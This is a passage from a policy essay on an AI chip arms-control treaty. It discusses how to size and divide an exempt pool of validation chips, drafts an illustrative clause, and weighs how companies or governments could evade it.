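An obvious objection to a fixed pool is that the number of chipmakers can grow. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, the chip company Broadcom recently began shipping the first AI chip for OpenAI, which had no chip of its own to test a few years ago. If every chipmaker is entitled to 1,000 test chips, the total grows with each new company. If the total stays fixed, established companies may use it all and keep newcomers out.

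A joint commission could approve increases, as START I allowed for space launch facilities and the launchers at them. The same article had no such provision for test launchers, so the negotiators evidently saw a difference. Civilian use of satellite launchers might expand, while the need for missile tests would not obviously grow as both forces shrank. AI chips are more like the satellite launchers, because their civilian use might also expand.

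The commission's weakness is that either side can refuse a larger pool. The United States could block one for Huawei to protect Nvidia, and China could do the reverse, without either having to admit the reason. Commissions can also be slow, and a chip may be out of date if permission takes two years.

An automatic increase would avoid these delays, but the parties would lose control of the pool's size. A temporary increase seems better. The commission could approve extra chips for one named design for a year, after which the places would lapse unless both sides agreed to extend them. The applicant would have to show from its test records that it was using the places it already had. If the commission refused, the old limit would stay in force, and the chipmaker could still test under the overall ceiling, which would cost it money but would not stop the project.

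### Dividing a national allowance

Under the missile treaties, each government owned all its test launchers and could divide them among its ranges as it liked. An American government with 5,000 places for validation chips would have to divide them among competing companies.

Dividing an allowance by sales would favour the largest company. Nvidia accounts for more than 66 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so it would get at least two-thirds of an American allowance, and a company with its first chip would get almost nothing. Equal shares would be generous to newcomers but tight for companies with many products, and would reward a company for splitting itself up. With 20 applicants, each would get 250 chips, barely enough for the main reliability test.

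An auction would give places to the companies that valued them most, and the prices would give the commission some evidence of whether the pool was too small. But a rich company could buy places to keep a rival from testing. The government could limit how many places any one company may hold, reserve some for newcomers and auction the rest for short terms. It could also run a public laboratory with test chips for several companies to use, if those companies trusted the laboratory with their unreleased designs.

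The treaty need not choose between these methods. New START let each side decide the composition of its own forces, and an AI agreement could similarly let each government decide how to divide its allowance. The agreement should still set a national total, so that new companies or subsidiaries could not enlarge the pool. It should also count a company's test chips against the allowance of its ultimate parent's country, wherever the laboratory is. In SALT II, each side made a general promise not to get around the treaty through other states. Such a general promise is hard to enforce against a company with laboratories in six countries, so an explicit counting rule would help.

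### An illustrative clause

The following clause is for validation chips only. Its numbers are illustrative.

> 1. Each party may exempt from its overall ceiling up to 5,000 validation chips, with a combined performance of no more than 30,000 H100-equivalents in the 8-bit format. No company, including its subsidiaries, may hold more than 1,000 of them.
> 2. Owners may keep these chips only at laboratories on an agreed list of no more than ten per party. No linked group may exceed 20 H100-equivalents.
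> 3. Owners may use these chips only to test the chips themselves and the systems built from them.
> 4. A chip may remain exempt for 18 months after it leaves the factory. Its owner must then destroy it in front of inspectors or register it under the overall ceiling. The owner may replace it with another exempt chip only after inspectors confirm the destruction or registration.
> 5. A joint commission reviews these limits every two years. It may approve a temporary increase for a named design. If the parties do not agree, the existing limits remain in force.

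With today's chips, the limit of 5,000 chips would matter most, since 5,000 B200s are only 11,250 H100-equivalents. After two or three years of growth at the measured rates, the limit on computing power would matter most instead. Even after four years, each of five chipmakers could probably keep between 400 and 780 new chips, enough for the main reliability test. But a server with eight of those chips would exceed the limit on links, and its owner would have to test it under the overall ceiling.

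A company could evade the clause by declaring ordinary working chips as validation chips and using them to serve customers. The company cap limits the gain to 1,000 chips. The limit on links makes a large training run impractical, but the company could still run models that fit on one server, and an inspector would find it hard to tell such work from a long software test. The clause would therefore leave room for some cheating of this kind, up to the company cap.

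A party could also report working chips as destroyed, hide them and refill the pool. If it replaced all 5,000 chips every 18 months, it could hide about 3,300 a year. Serial numbers and observed destruction would make this harder, though the party could present factory rejects with false markings instead. To catch rejects, inspectors could ask to switch on each chip before its owner destroyed it. But a chip that had really failed in testing would not start either, so inspectors would have to compare the failures with the test records and accept some doubt.

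If the hidden chips were as fast as the B200, they would total about 7,500 H100-equivalents a year. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A government that wanted a secret cluster would probably find it easier to buy chips that no inspector had listed.
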